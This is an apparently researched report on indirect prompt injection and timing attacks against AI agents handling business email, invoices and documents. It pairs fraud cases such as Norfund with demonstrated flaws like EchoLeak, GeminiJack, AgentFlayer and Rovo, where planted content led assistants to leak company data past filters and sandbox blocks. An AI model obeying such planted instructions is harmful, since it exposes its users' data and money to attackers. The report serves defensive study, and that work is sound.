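# Timing and context injection attacks on AI agents in business workflows

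## How AI agents read business messages and how planted content can steer them

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps by calling tools such as email, file storage or a payment system. Companies now give agents routine office work, including sorting support tickets, answering customers and registering invoices. This work requires reading what outsiders write, so anyone who can add text to an email thread, a shared document or a ticket can try to influence what the agent does next. Planted content is text or a file that an attacker places where an agent will read it. In timing and context injection attacks, planted content reaches the agent in the middle of a task, at a moment or in surroundings that make it look like an ordinary part of the job.

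### One invoice, step by step

Suppose an employee asks an agent to pay the latest invoice from a packaging supplier. The agent searches the mailbox, reads the thread with that supplier, and opens the attached PDF. It then checks the quantity and price against the purchase record and prepares a payment. Apart from the employee's one-sentence request, everything the agent relied on came from other people and systems after the task had begun. Such mid-workflow input is normal in office work, and nearly all of it is harmless.

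*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs OpenAI's coding agent, and the same pattern fits the agent handling the invoice. A program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as opening a file. The program executes the call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model returns a final answer. Each new prompt begins with the entire previous one, so a sentence that entered from the email thread at step two is still there when the agent fills in the payee at step nine.

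Every model has a maximum prompt length. Near that limit, Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter representation, which in an early version was a written summary. If the summary doesn't record whether an account number came from the user or from an attachment, nobody can tell from the prompt.

Microsoft sells a similar agent for Business Central, its accounting and management system. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* says the agent monitors a mailbox, extracts the details from PDF invoices, identifies the vendor and drafts a purchase invoice. It works through the screens without a fixed script, choosing each step from captions, tooltips, page data and its own instructions. It does not pay anyone. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, it only creates drafts, and a person must approve any new vendor and any step from draft to purchase invoice. New vendors stay blocked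 until someone clears them, usually after calling the vendor's finance department. The overview lists purchase-order matching as unsupported, but *Purchase Order Matching with the Business Central Payables Agent*, from Dynamics Communities, reports that version 27.3 added it. The imaginary agent above has more freedom, and the harm an attacker could do depends a good deal on where a company has put such limits.

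### One stream of text

A clerk reading the thread can see who wrote each message, but a language model receives the whole thread as a single sequence of tokens, the small units of text it processes. All the tokens pass through the same attention mechanism, which calculates how each token relates to the others. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) traces the problem to the fact that nothing built into the model separates instructions from data.

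Older software has a way to separate instructions from data. A database can receive a query in one slot and a customer's name in another, and it will never execute the name, whatever the customer typed. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because they only predict the next token from the text so far.

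Developers try to make up for this by labeling each part of the prompt with a role. Bolin lists four, from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user, assistant. Agents often have another role for tool results. AI companies train their models to respect the ranking. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" that gives every instruction an authority level. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) distinguishes principals, the parties on whose behalf the model acts, from everything else in the conversation, including documents, search results and tool results. Under the constitution, the model should treat instructions found in such material as information. In its example, a user shares an email that contains instructions, and the model should take note of them and then act on what its principals want.

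These documents describe intended behaviour, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls the labels useful engineering practice that creates no hard security boundary. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages in different role labels and trained simple classifiers to recognise the role from the model's internal activity. Because only the label varied, the classifiers could learn only the label's effect on that activity. Yet when the researchers applied them to injected text, the classifiers identified the role that the text imitated rather than the one on its label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attackers' success rate rose with this measured confusion, from 2% in the group with the least confusion to 70% in the group with the most. This suggests that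 a model identifies the speaker's role largely from how the text sounds.

A supplier's email is harder for an agent to handle than a random web page because business correspondence is full of requests, such as to pay by the 30th, quote a reference, or send the remittance advice to a new office. An agent that ignored every request in an email would be useless for settling invoices, so it must separate the requests that belong to its task from those that don't, using the same next-token prediction it uses for everything else.

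### Indirect prompt injection and the confused deputy

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for steering an agent through planted content, without access to the user's own instructions. The attacker writes something, an application later retrieves it, and the model treats it as an instruction. Early work on manipulating language models had assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake and colleagues identified email as a delivery channel, with personal assistants and AI-equipped mail programs as the recipients. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications built on GPT-4. These examples, from early 2023, show that such attacks are possible but don't measure how often they succeed.

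An agent's output can look normal even when planted content has steered it. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a provider who controls only the content about its own product. The provider cannot change the product's published facts, the agent's permissions or the user's private data, but it can try to steer the agent towards a recommendation that serves the provider's aim while remaining accurate and relevant to the task. Task tampering is even harder to notice, because the planted content corrupts one detail of the current job, such as an amount or a recipient, without giving the agent a new task. A check that looks only for stray commands would therefore find little to flag.

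Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) named the underlying fault long before language models. It tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, the program that translates source code, had permission to write usage statistics to a system directory. Users could also choose a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it open the file, and the debugging output overwrote the company's billing records.

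The code was correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy argues that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", its own licence and the user's request, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. He favoured fixing this with a capability, a single token that both identifies a file and permits writing to it. Users could then give the compiler only those files they were already allowed to change.

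The invoice agent is in the same position as the compiler. It has the company's permission to prepare payments, and it reads text from people who lack that permission but can write down an account number. Acting for someone with fewer powers can be legitimate. For example, a payment gateway moves money that its customer cannot move directly, and *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) counts this as proper delegation because the customer is entitled to cause the payment. A deputy is confused when the request specifies a target that the requester had no right to affect.

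Sources disagree on whether Hardy's fix would work for language models. David C thinks a classical confused deputy can be repaired, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does. The more hopeful LLMON work trains models on prompts divided into typed blocks, where only an explicit call that names an instruction and its data triggers any action. However, the model still learns that boundary from examples, which makes it weaker than a database's separate slots for instructions and data. David C's caution seems the better starting point for anyone whose agent can handle money.

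### Context, and three meanings of timing

In these attacks, "context" means the surrounding material that makes an input look routine, whereas engineers use the word for all the text in a model's prompt. For example, a message about a changed delivery address would look odd coming from a stranger, but it looks routine as the fourth reply in a thread that quotes the right order number. The thread is only weak evidence that the message belongs there, because anyone who can read the thread can write a message that fits it.

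"Timing" covers three separate things. One is the moment in the business transaction, such as the days between an order and its invoice, or the day before a payment deadline. People are as exposed to attacks timed this way as software is, and criminals who commit invoice fraud against human staff rely on such timing.

Timing can also refer to the step in the agent's task at which it reads a message. An email that arrives on the due date may be the first thing the agent reads or the last, depending on which tools it calls and when, and the arrival date doesn't show which. The text can also keep influencing the agent after the step at which it was read. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts attacks partly by how long they last: some take effect within a single call to the model, some last for a session, and some persist across sessions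 because the agent has stored the planted content in its memory.

An agent may also act on a document that has changed since the agent checked it. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Unlike the problems above, it can occur even when the model judged the document correctly, because that judgement is out of date by the time the agent acts. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for such flaws in AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, chat, travel and office tasks. Of 66 tasks that needed at least two tool calls, they found 56 in which an early call read something and a later call assumed that it had not changed. They labelled the tasks by hand and attacked none of them, so the 56 are opportunities for attack, not successful attacks. In their simulated chat workspace, the average gap between two such calls was 1.7 seconds. The gap is far longer when an invoice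 waits overnight for a manager's approval.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a literature review, found only two papers on this third meaning. One is Lilienthal and Hong's. The other reports that the same flaw is common and exploitable in ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change after an agent plans a click and before it clicks.

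### Authenticity and authority

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to handle customer refunds. A supplier emails to say that one batch of kettles is faulty and that the retailer should refund every buyer in full, without asking for the goods back. A real employee sent the email from the supplier's own account, and the batch really is faulty. The supplier may decide what to credit the retailer, but it still has no right to set the retailer's refund policy.

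An input is authentic if it really comes from the source it names, and it has authority if that source is entitled to settle the particular decision. Better proof of the sender would not help in the kettles example, because the sender was never in doubt. A change of bank details is the opposite case. A supplier is entitled to choose which account receives its money, so authority is hardly in question and the decision depends on whether the message is real. That is why companies telephone a vendor before they approve its account. An agent that applied one general level of trust to all messages from a supplier would get one of the two cases wrong.

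Even when a source passes both tests, the agent may do something the source did not intend. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a cryptographically signed token proves that the holder of a key delegated authority, but not that a person intended the specific action the agent eventually takes. An employee who asks an agent to settle an invoice has approved that goal, but nobody has approved the account number the agent pays.

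### What each kind of evidence can show

Records of invoice fraud document real losses and the moments in business that criminals chose to exploit, but the victims were people, so the records don't measure how an agent would respond. Demonstrations against workplace products provide more direct evidence. They show that planted content could cause harm in one version of one product, under conditions the researchers arranged, but not how often it would work or whether any criminal used it. Attempts collected from live email and websites prove that somebody tried. The people who find them seldom learn whether an agent complied, and they find only the patterns they thought to look for.

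Controlled experiments are the best way to isolate a cause, because researchers can run the same task with and without the planted content and compare the results. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacked runs that end in a harmful result defined in advance. However, the experiments are artificial. Wang and colleagues simulated all their users, and they caution that their rates describe behaviour on a benchmark, not effects on real people. Fixed sets of attacks can also make a model look more secure than it is. Ye and colleagues point out that a model may resist an attack because it recognises that the text comes from outside, or merely because it met that attack in training, and only recognising the source protects it against new attacks. They cite human testers who reached success rates near 100% against models with almost perfect benchmark scores. Tests of defences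 have a similar limitation, since their results hold for the attacks that the testers tried. Theory can show what follows from a definition of authority, but not whether a company's own permissions fit that definition.

Literature reviews share these limits and are also limited by what their searches leave out. Chu narrowed 1,634 records to 116 papers, using a search procedure that excludes nearly all vendor advisories, red-team reports and hacker conference talks, where many flaws in commercial products are first disclosed.

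## Business email compromise: what recorded fraud cases show

Business email compromise is fraud in which a criminal impersonates a business contact, or takes over the contact's email account, to obtain money or data. Criminals were inserting false payment instructions into genuine correspondence years before companies let AI agents read their email, so these cases form the longest record of attacks timed to real transactions.

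### Reported losses and what they leave out

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) counted 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Only investment fraud cost victims more. In each of the two previous years, IC3 counted about 21,500 complaints, with losses of $2.95 billion in 2023 and $2.77 billion in 2024. Losses rose about 3% from 2023 to 2025, while losses to investment fraud nearly doubled.

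Business email compromise made up about 2.5% of all complaints in 2025 but nearly 15% of all losses. The average loss was roughly $123,000 per complaint, compared with $20,699 for all types of crime. This average probably combines many failed attempts with a few very large thefts. Australia's cyber security agency received about 4,600 reports of business email compromise in one 12-month period, and only about a third involved a financial loss, according to Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox*.

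The American totals count only complaints that victims chose to submit, and CyberScoop notes that an unknown number of victims never report the crime. But the category is wider than its name suggests, because the FBI includes individuals who work with suppliers or make wire transfers, and several of its examples are people buying a house. IC3 analysts also give each complaint a single crime type and may revise the loss later. The main gap for studying timing is that the published tables sort complaints by age, state and type of crime, not by the business event that the criminal exploited, so that information can come only from individual cases.

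The totals also can't show how often an AI agent was deceived. IC3 labeled 135 complaints of business email compromise "AI related", with losses of $30.3 million. The label covers any complaint that mentions AI. The FBI's examples are chatbots that write convincing emails and software that clones voices, but a fraud in which the victim's own agent prepared the payment would get the same label.

### Google and Facebook: real debts, false accounts

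Between 2013 and 2015, Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian citizen, obtained more than $120 million from two American internet companies by diverting payments they owed to a supplier. According to *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison For Theft*, a December 2019 press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, the companies regularly did multimillion-dollar business with an Asian hardware manufacturer. Rimasauskas registered a company in Latvia under the manufacturer's name and opened accounts for it at banks in Latvia and Cyprus. Emails that appeared to come from the manufacturer's staff then directed the companies to pay what they owed into those accounts. The prosecutors did not name the victims, but CyberScoop identified them as Facebook, which lost $99 million, and Google, which lost $23 million. The manufacturer was Quanta, which built servers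 and other components for both.

The employees who sent the money believed they were paying Quanta for goods and services it had supplied, but the accounts were not Quanta's. The payment requests were credible because the companies regularly made large purchases from Quanta, so the criminals did not depend on any one date. Matching each payment to an order and a delivery would not have exposed the fraud, because the orders and deliveries were genuine. Nor would comparing the account holder's name with the supplier's. The missing check was to ask Quanta about the new accounts, using contact details the companies already held. This is an inference from how the scheme worked, since the prosecutors' release does not describe the companies' payment controls.

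Rimasauskas also deceived the banks. He arranged for them to receive forged invoices, contracts and letters with false company stamps to explain the large sums arriving. He then moved the money quickly through accounts in at least six jurisdictions.

It is hard to say how much the companies got back. The judge ordered Rimasauskas to forfeit $49.7 million and pay $26.5 million in restitution. CyberScoop reported that he had to repay the full amount, but the official figures are lower. The court order also doesn't establish how much of that money the companies received.

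### Norfund: a loan payment that criminals saw coming

Norfund, the Norwegian state's investment fund for developing countries, lost $10 million in March 2020. Riksrevisjonen, Norway's national audit office, reconstructed what happened. In September 2019, criminals took over the email account of an employee in Norfund's Bangkok office, probably through phishing. For months they read the correspondence and learned how the fund made payments. By early March they knew that Norfund was about to transfer a large loan to LOLC, a microfinance institution in Cambodia. They created false addresses for staff at both organisations and placed themselves between the two. On 10 March, posing as LOLC, they sent Norfund changed payment details for an account in Mexico. Norfund paid on 16 March.

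Norfund's staff believed they were disbursing an agreed loan to the agreed borrower, and the amount and the month were as they expected. Norfund (2020) described the false messages as realistic in structure, content and language, and the name on the Mexican account matched the borrower's. The account's location in Mexico was perhaps a reason to question the payment. Norfund told the auditors that a payment to Cambodia would not usually go through Mexico, but its payments often passed through third countries because some borrowers' countries lack good financial institutions. Terje Fjeldvær, head of fraud prevention at Norfund's bank, DNB, said that criminals who can read both sides' email initiate payments that "deviate very little from ordinary payments".

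According to Riksrevisjonen, staff followed the fund's payment routines. Those routines allowed staff to agree payment details by email alone, which Norfund later accepted was not enough. Nobody confirmed the new account with LOLC through a channel the criminals did not control.

After the money had gone, the criminals told LOLC that Covid-19 had delayed the payment and told Norfund that LOLC had received it. As a result, 45 days passed before the fraud came to light on 30 April, when LOLC wrote that the Mexican account was not its own. At about the same time, someone tried to redirect another Norfund payment, also meant for a recipient in Cambodia, to the same Mexican bank. An employee questioned the change, the real recipient confirmed that the account wasn't theirs, and the attempt failed.

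Microsoft, which hosted Norfund's email, had already sent three alerts about the compromised account and closed it in January 2020. Somebody soon reopened it, and no record shows who. In August 2018, Norfund had ordered multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, but it only came into use on 7 April 2020, three weeks after the payment. PwC, which investigated for Norfund's board, thought this measure would have made the break-in harder but could not rule out that the fraud would have happened anyway.

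Norfund's public statement in May 2020 mentioned no recovered money. By the time the auditors wrote their report, the police and Norfund had each begun proceedings against the Mexican bank.

The order for multi-factor authentication had followed an earlier fraud, in which the stolen money was owed to Norfund. Alios, a partner in Tanzania and Zambia, owed Norfund a loan instalment of $800,000. Criminals sent Alios a copy of Norfund's invoice with a different account number and said that Norfund had a new account for instalments. The account belonged to another Norwegian company that banked with DNB, so unlike the Mexican account, it was in the right country and at the right bank. Alios paid, and the fraud surfaced in June 2018, after Norfund sent a reminder about the overdue instalment and Alios produced proof of payment. Investigators found no sign of a break-in at Norfund. A rule that flagged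 unusual countries would have missed this payment, though it might have caught the one in 2020.

### Orion: a large loss with few public details

In a regulatory filing of 12 August 2024, reproduced by Board Cybersecurity (2024), the Luxembourg carbon black manufacturer Orion S.A. reported that criminals had targeted an employee and induced several wire transfers. It expected a charge of about $60 million unless it recovered some of the money. Press reports, such as The Record's *Carbon black supplier Orion loses $60 million in business email compromise scam*, described the case as business email compromise, but Orion's spokesperson declined to explain it in detail. The case is good evidence of how large the losses can be, but it provides no evidence about timing because these accounts do not establish what the employee believed, which business event made the requests plausible, or which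 check was missing.

The company's income statements, as compiled by edgar.tools, show a net loss of $59 million from misappropriation in 2024 and a recovery of $7 million in 2025, about 12% of the loss.

### Hijacked and fabricated threads

In thread hijacking, criminals enter an existing email conversation to exploit its credibility, as happened at Norfund. Other criminals invent the conversation and send the target one email with a false history quoted beneath it. Baskin (2026), in *Key findings from the 2026 Sublime Email Threat Research Report*, reports that the two methods together made up 28.1% of the business email compromise attacks that Sublime Security, an email security company, observed in 2025. In Baskin's example, a finance officer sees several days of apparent discussion about paying for a purchase order, which makes the request at the top seem more trustworthy.

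Eaton, also at Sublime, describes an invented thread sent to an employee of a company that supposedly owed money to the software firm ServiceNow. The quoted history contained a notice that an invoice was coming, a colleague's confirmation that the company expected it, a reminder and an approval. None of these exchanges had taken place, although the colleague was a real employee. Traces in the email's code suggested that the criminals had used AI to write the thread. An attached tax form still contained its revision history, which linked it to attacks that impersonated several other suppliers. The criminals at Norfund had spent more than five months reading genuine messages to learn the context, whereas these attackers made it up, and Eaton thinks they may have used a template.

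Sublime's percentages come from its own customers' mail, and the company sells protection against these attacks. The 28.1% figure covers attacks Sublime observed. It doesn't show how many of them led to a payment, or how many used a stolen thread, which requires access to somebody's mailbox, rather than an invented one.

The *2026 Attack Landscape Report* (Baron and Swantek, 2026) from a competitor, Abnormal AI, has a different emphasis. It draws on nearly 800,000 email attacks against the company's customers in the second half of 2025. In 61% of business email compromise, the attacker posed as a supplier, and simple impersonation accounted for 87.5% of those attacks. The report treats entirely invented threads as the most brazen cases. The two companies have different customers and may define their categories differently, so their figures don't necessarily conflict. A third firm, LevelBlue,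 also noted fake threads when it reported a 15% rise in business email compromise during 2025, according to BetaNews' *BEC attacks up 15 percent in 2025 and getting more sophisticated*. Attackers now seem to use false conversation histories routinely, but the share of losses these cause is unknown.

### The controls that firms adopted

An out-of-band check confirms a request through a separate channel already known to be good, such as a phone number on file. Dynamic Business reports that Australia's cyber security agency recommends this for unusual payments and changes of account details, and that the agency attributes part of small firms' exposure to their reliance on trust and email for such changes. In the cases above, the best evidence for these checks comes from comparing two payments at Norfund. In March 2020, the money was sent after nobody reached LOLC about the Mexican account. A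 later attempt failed because an employee's question reached the genuine recipient. This is only one comparison, and whoever asked the question was already suspicious. Still, it is clear how the check works, since only the real recipient could say whether the account was theirs.

The same case shows how a check can fail while appearing to succeed. After the March payment, the criminals, writing as LOLC, falsely told Norfund that LOLC had the money. A reply within a compromised thread goes to whoever controls the thread, and a call to a phone number in the suspicious email can reach the same people.

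Two-person approval requires one employee to enter a payment and another to release it. There is less evidence that it stops this kind of fraud, and none of these cases tests it directly. It protects well against a dishonest employee or a typing error, because the second person has no part in the first person's plan or mistake. But business email compromise misleads honest people, and if both employees rely on the same forged email, the second approval adds little. Riksrevisjonen found that Norfund had designed its controls mainly to prevent fraud by its own staff and had given less attention to outside criminals. The invented thread that Eaton describes included a colleague's approval. Two-person approval offers more protection when the second person must check a source the first did not, such as the supplier's existing bank record or the supplier itself.

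Rapid bank recall starts after the money has been sent, and the FBI's process for it is called the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. According to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, a team at IC3 sends the details of a qualifying transfer to a contact at the receiving bank and asks the bank to freeze the account. In 2025, the FBI used the process in 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion and froze $679 million, or 58%.

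The 58% covers all kinds of fraud. Business email compromise used to account for most of the incidents, but in 2025 the FBI saw more cases of fake technical support and of criminals taking over bank accounts. The 3,900 incidents are also a small selection from the 452,868 complaints of online fraud that IC3 received. Frozen money still has to be returned to the victim. The 58% therefore shows that freezing works in many of the cases the FBI takes up, but a company that has just lost money can't treat the figure as its chance of recovering the money.

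Three of the FBI's cases from 2025 show that recalling a fraudulent transfer depends on the receiving bank acting while it still holds the money. In March, a Missouri property buyer received false wiring instructions that appeared to come from the title company handling the closing. The buyer sent more than $1.3 million, and the FBI had the receiving account frozen. In April, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank asked the sending bank to confirm the instructions. They were false, and the sending bank recalled the money. In August, homebuyers' advisers could not get an answer from the receiving bank after a $449,000 transfer, but the bank responded to the FBI and still held the full amount.

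The fraudsters misled those buyers with an email that appeared to come from their attorneys. In each case, the recovery request arrived while the money could still be retrieved. At Norfund, false reassurances delayed any such request by 45 days.

### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

The clerks in these cases judged a payment instruction by how well it fitted the transaction they already knew about. An agent that handles invoices from the same email thread has much the same information, so it shares this weakness. A quoted message is only text in the latest email, so neither a clerk nor an agent can tell from the quotation whether anyone ever sent the original. Email authentication can help establish which domain sent the latest message, but not whether that domain belongs to the real supplier. An agent that replies to a suspicious email to ask whether it is genuine repeats the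 mistake of trusting a channel that the criminal may control.

Some human weaknesses probably matter less for agents, which don't get tired at the end of the month or worry about annoying a senior manager. An agent can compare every account number with the supplier's record, however many invoices arrive. Ordinary software can do this without a language model, and can hold any payment to a new account until a person has cleared it. Agents may still be susceptible to pressure, because language models learn from human writing, in which people often give way to urgent requests. The fraud records can't show whether models do the same.

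A finance clerk can also phone a supplier, ask a colleague whether a purchase took place, or remember that this borrower has never used a bank in Mexico. An agent may not be able to do these things, because it has only the tools and records that its company provides. If it can read email and prepare payments but has no independent way to reach the supplier, it can't carry out the check that stopped the second attempt at Norfund. This is a limitation of the deployment as much as of the model, and a company can remove it by connecting the agent to verified supplier records or by sending every change of account to a person who will phone the supplier.

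An agent's speed may also make fraud harder to stop. Six days passed between the false instruction to Norfund and the payment, and somebody could have contacted LOLC in that time, though nobody did. An agent with permission to pay immediately would remove that interval without giving the bank any more time to recall the money. If two copies of the same model replaced both people in a two-person approval, they would be likely to make the same mistake when reading the same thread, so the second approval would be even less independent than that of a colleague who relies on the same email.

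We can learn about authenticity from these cases but little about authority, because Quanta, LOLC and Norfund each had the right to choose their own accounts.

The recorded fraud cases also leave out a danger to AI agents that human clerks hardly face. The criminals had to persuade employees that something false was true, since an employee who found a command meant for a computer in an invoice would have no reason to obey it. An agent might treat the same text as an instruction. Dynamic Business reports that by October 2026 the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails that carried a separate message for the AI system reading the inbox.

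## Flaws that researchers demonstrated in workplace AI products

By the time Barracuda reported those emails, security researchers had spent almost two years showing that planted content could make commercial office assistants disclose company data. In most of these cases, a researcher builds an attack against a test account, reports it privately to the vendor, and publishes the findings after the vendor fixes the flaw. Some flaws receive a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and a severity score from 0 to 10. The products run on the vendors' servers, so a fix usually reaches every customer without anyone installing anything.

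### EchoLeak: one email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant inside Microsoft's office programs. Employees use it to draft emails, summarise documents and ask questions about company information. Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, discovered EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Copilot that let a stranger extract some of that information by sending an employee a single email. Reddy and Gujral (2025) give the fullest academic account in *EchoLeak*, but they worked entirely from published material and did not reproduce the attack.

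Before Copilot answers a question, it searches the employee's mail and files for related passages and adds them to the model's prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The search can return emails from outside the company as well as internal documents. In Reddy and Gujral's description, the attacker has no account at the company and cannot query Copilot. The attacker can only send an email or a document and wait for an employee to use Copilot for ordinary work. Copilot can read the employee's email and any file the employee can open.

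The planted email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot about something it mentioned, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Copilot then retrieved the email, followed its instructions, and put confidential details into its answer in a form that caused the employee's own program to send them to the attacker's server. Researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee only had to use Copilot normally, without opening the email or clicking on anything. The leak might therefore happen days after the email arrived.

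Microsoft had three safeguards that should have prevented this attack. A classifier screened incoming content for planted instructions, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule restricted which servers the page could contact. Aim Labs got past all three. If the browser rule alone had held, an employee would have had to click a link before any data left. Although three layers failed in this case, Reddy and Gujral conclude that no single measure is enough and that companies need several layers of defence.

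Aim Labs had a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft made initial repairs in the spring, deployed the full fix on its servers in May, and published an advisory on 11 June, the same day Aim Labs released its research. Microsoft rated the flaw critical. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists two severity scores, 9.3 and 7.5. The lower score is based on a serious loss of confidentiality but no ability to alter data or interrupt the service.

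Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak in a real attack. Reddy and Gujral write in their timeline that later analyses confirmed the "absence" of exploitation. Microsoft's statement doesn't support that, because an attack could have happened without Microsoft being able to detect it.

### Willison's three conditions

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to take data from an AI system in commercial use. The only known leak, however, was the researchers' own demonstration. Simon Willison, a software developer who follows such flaws on his blog, wrote in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025) that he had already seen attacks of this type in a dozen products.

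A system is open to this kind of data theft whenever it meets three conditions that Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": it has access to private data, it reads content that an attacker could have written, and it can send data out. Copilot met the first condition by design, since it needs to read company files to be useful. It met the second when its search returned a stranger's email, and the third because displaying an answer could cause a request to an outside server. Aim Labs proposed the term "LLM scope violation" for the flaw, but Willison saw no need for a new term because he traced the flaw to the familiar problem of mixing all sources in one prompt.

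The conditions are useful because they direct attention away from the wording of any particular attack, and they suggest that removing any one of them would prevent the theft. But they only describe data theft. An agent that can change a supplier's bank record could do serious harm even if it had no way to send data out, because the attacker would collect the money without needing to see the company's files.

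### ReLeak: Copilot's inbox again

On 3 December 2026, almost eighteen months after EchoLeak became public, Vitaly Simonovich of the network security company Cato Networks described three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot in *ReLeak* (2026). An attacker again needed only to send an email, which Copilot retrieved when the employee next made a suitable request (AIAIAI.FYI, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026). Copilot could reach the employee's work emails, chats and files. Each attack sent the data out in a different way, and at least one got past a documented block on outbound traffic from Copilot's sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain what happens inside it.

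Microsoft fixed the three flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026. Cato knows of no real attack that used them. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) opens by attributing to Microsoft a statement that no customers were affected, but the rest of the article reports only Cato's statement, which is safer to rely on.

Faisal also reports that the researchers think "too little progress has been made" since they exposed the earlier flaw. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft reportedly responded to EchoLeak by adding options to keep outside messages out of some of Copilot's answers, and it began to strip certain links and images from incoming content. These changes may have stopped many unpublished attacks, but in 2026 a stranger's email could still end up in the same prompt as confidential company files.

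### Shared documents and calendars

A shared document can affect everyone whose assistant searches it, while an email goes only to its recipients. Noma Labs, Noma Security's research team, found a flaw of this kind in Google's Gemini Enterprise, which lets employees search their company's information by asking questions, and named it GeminiJack. According to Noma's report, quoted in Security Affairs' *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration*, the flaw had also been present in an earlier product, Vertex AI Search, and an attacker could use a shared Google document, a calendar invitation or an email. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* adds that other kinds of content in Google Workspace, Google's set of office programs, could also be used if Gemini Enterprise had access to them.

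An ordinary search, such as one for the company's budgets, was enough to make the system retrieve the planted content. Expert Insights' *GeminiJack Flaw Shows How A Single Poisoned Workspace File Could Hijack Enterprise* (9 December 2025) says that any employee's search could do this, and that data from Gmail, Docs and Calendar was at risk. Noma called the cause an architectural weakness, meaning that it lay in how the system combined search results rather than in a single coding error. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* says attackers could have exploited the flaw, which Google has since fixed. It is not established whether anyone exploited it before the fix.

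ChatGPT had a comparable weakness in Connectors, a feature that links it to services such as Google Drive, SharePoint and GitHub. Michael Bargury and Tamir Ishay Sharbat presented the attack, AgentFlayer, at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. They showed that one planted document could make ChatGPT search a connected Google Drive for API keys (passwords that programs use to access a service) and send them to an outside server. OODA Loop notes that the keys belonged to a demonstration account. According to Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, the researchers' own account, data in any other connected service would also have been exposed.

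Accounts differ on how the document would reach the assistant. Zenity Labs describes a user who receives a file from an untrusted source and uploads it to ChatGPT for a summary. According to The Decoder, the document would only need to appear in the user's Drive, for example because somebody shared it, before the user asked about something harmless such as a recent meeting. In that version the attacker can deliver the file without the victim choosing it, which is closer to what happened with EchoLeak and would be harder for a careful employee to avoid.

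OpenAI already checked the outside addresses that ChatGPT could contact, which blocked the researchers' first attempt, but they found a way around the check. The Decoder reports that OpenAI quickly closed the route they demonstrated, and that the attack could extract only small amounts of data, not whole documents. Even a small amount can be harmful, because an API key is short and can give access to much more.

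The least settled case concerns Rovo, an assistant from the software company Atlassian that works across Jira, where companies track tickets, and Confluence, where they keep internal documents. In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, a user uploads a document that contains planted instructions and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence as requested, but it also sends what it finds to an outside server. A user who returned to the conversation later would see the suggested ticket updates and no sign of the leak. PromptArmor, which sells security reviews of AI products, says an attacker could also place the instructions in support tickets or other connected applications, though its demonstration used an uploaded file.

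PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on 23 May 2026, and Atlassian assigned a case number two days later. PromptArmor sent two more messages, received no reply, and published on 5 August, while Rovo was still vulnerable. The Hacker News (2026) found no confirmation of a fix as of 8 August. It also objected to the label "zero-click", since the victim has to give Rovo the planted document and make a request. PromptArmor's narrower claim that Rovo can transfer data without separate approval is easier to defend.

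Turning off Rovo's web search did not make companies safer, according to PromptArmor, because Rovo could still open web addresses with another tool. The Hacker News points out that only PromptArmor has reported this. Atlassian's documentation doesn't specify whether the setting should cover addresses that Rovo composes itself, so an administrator could reasonably have believed that it prevented Rovo from leaking data this way.

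### Support tickets and public forms

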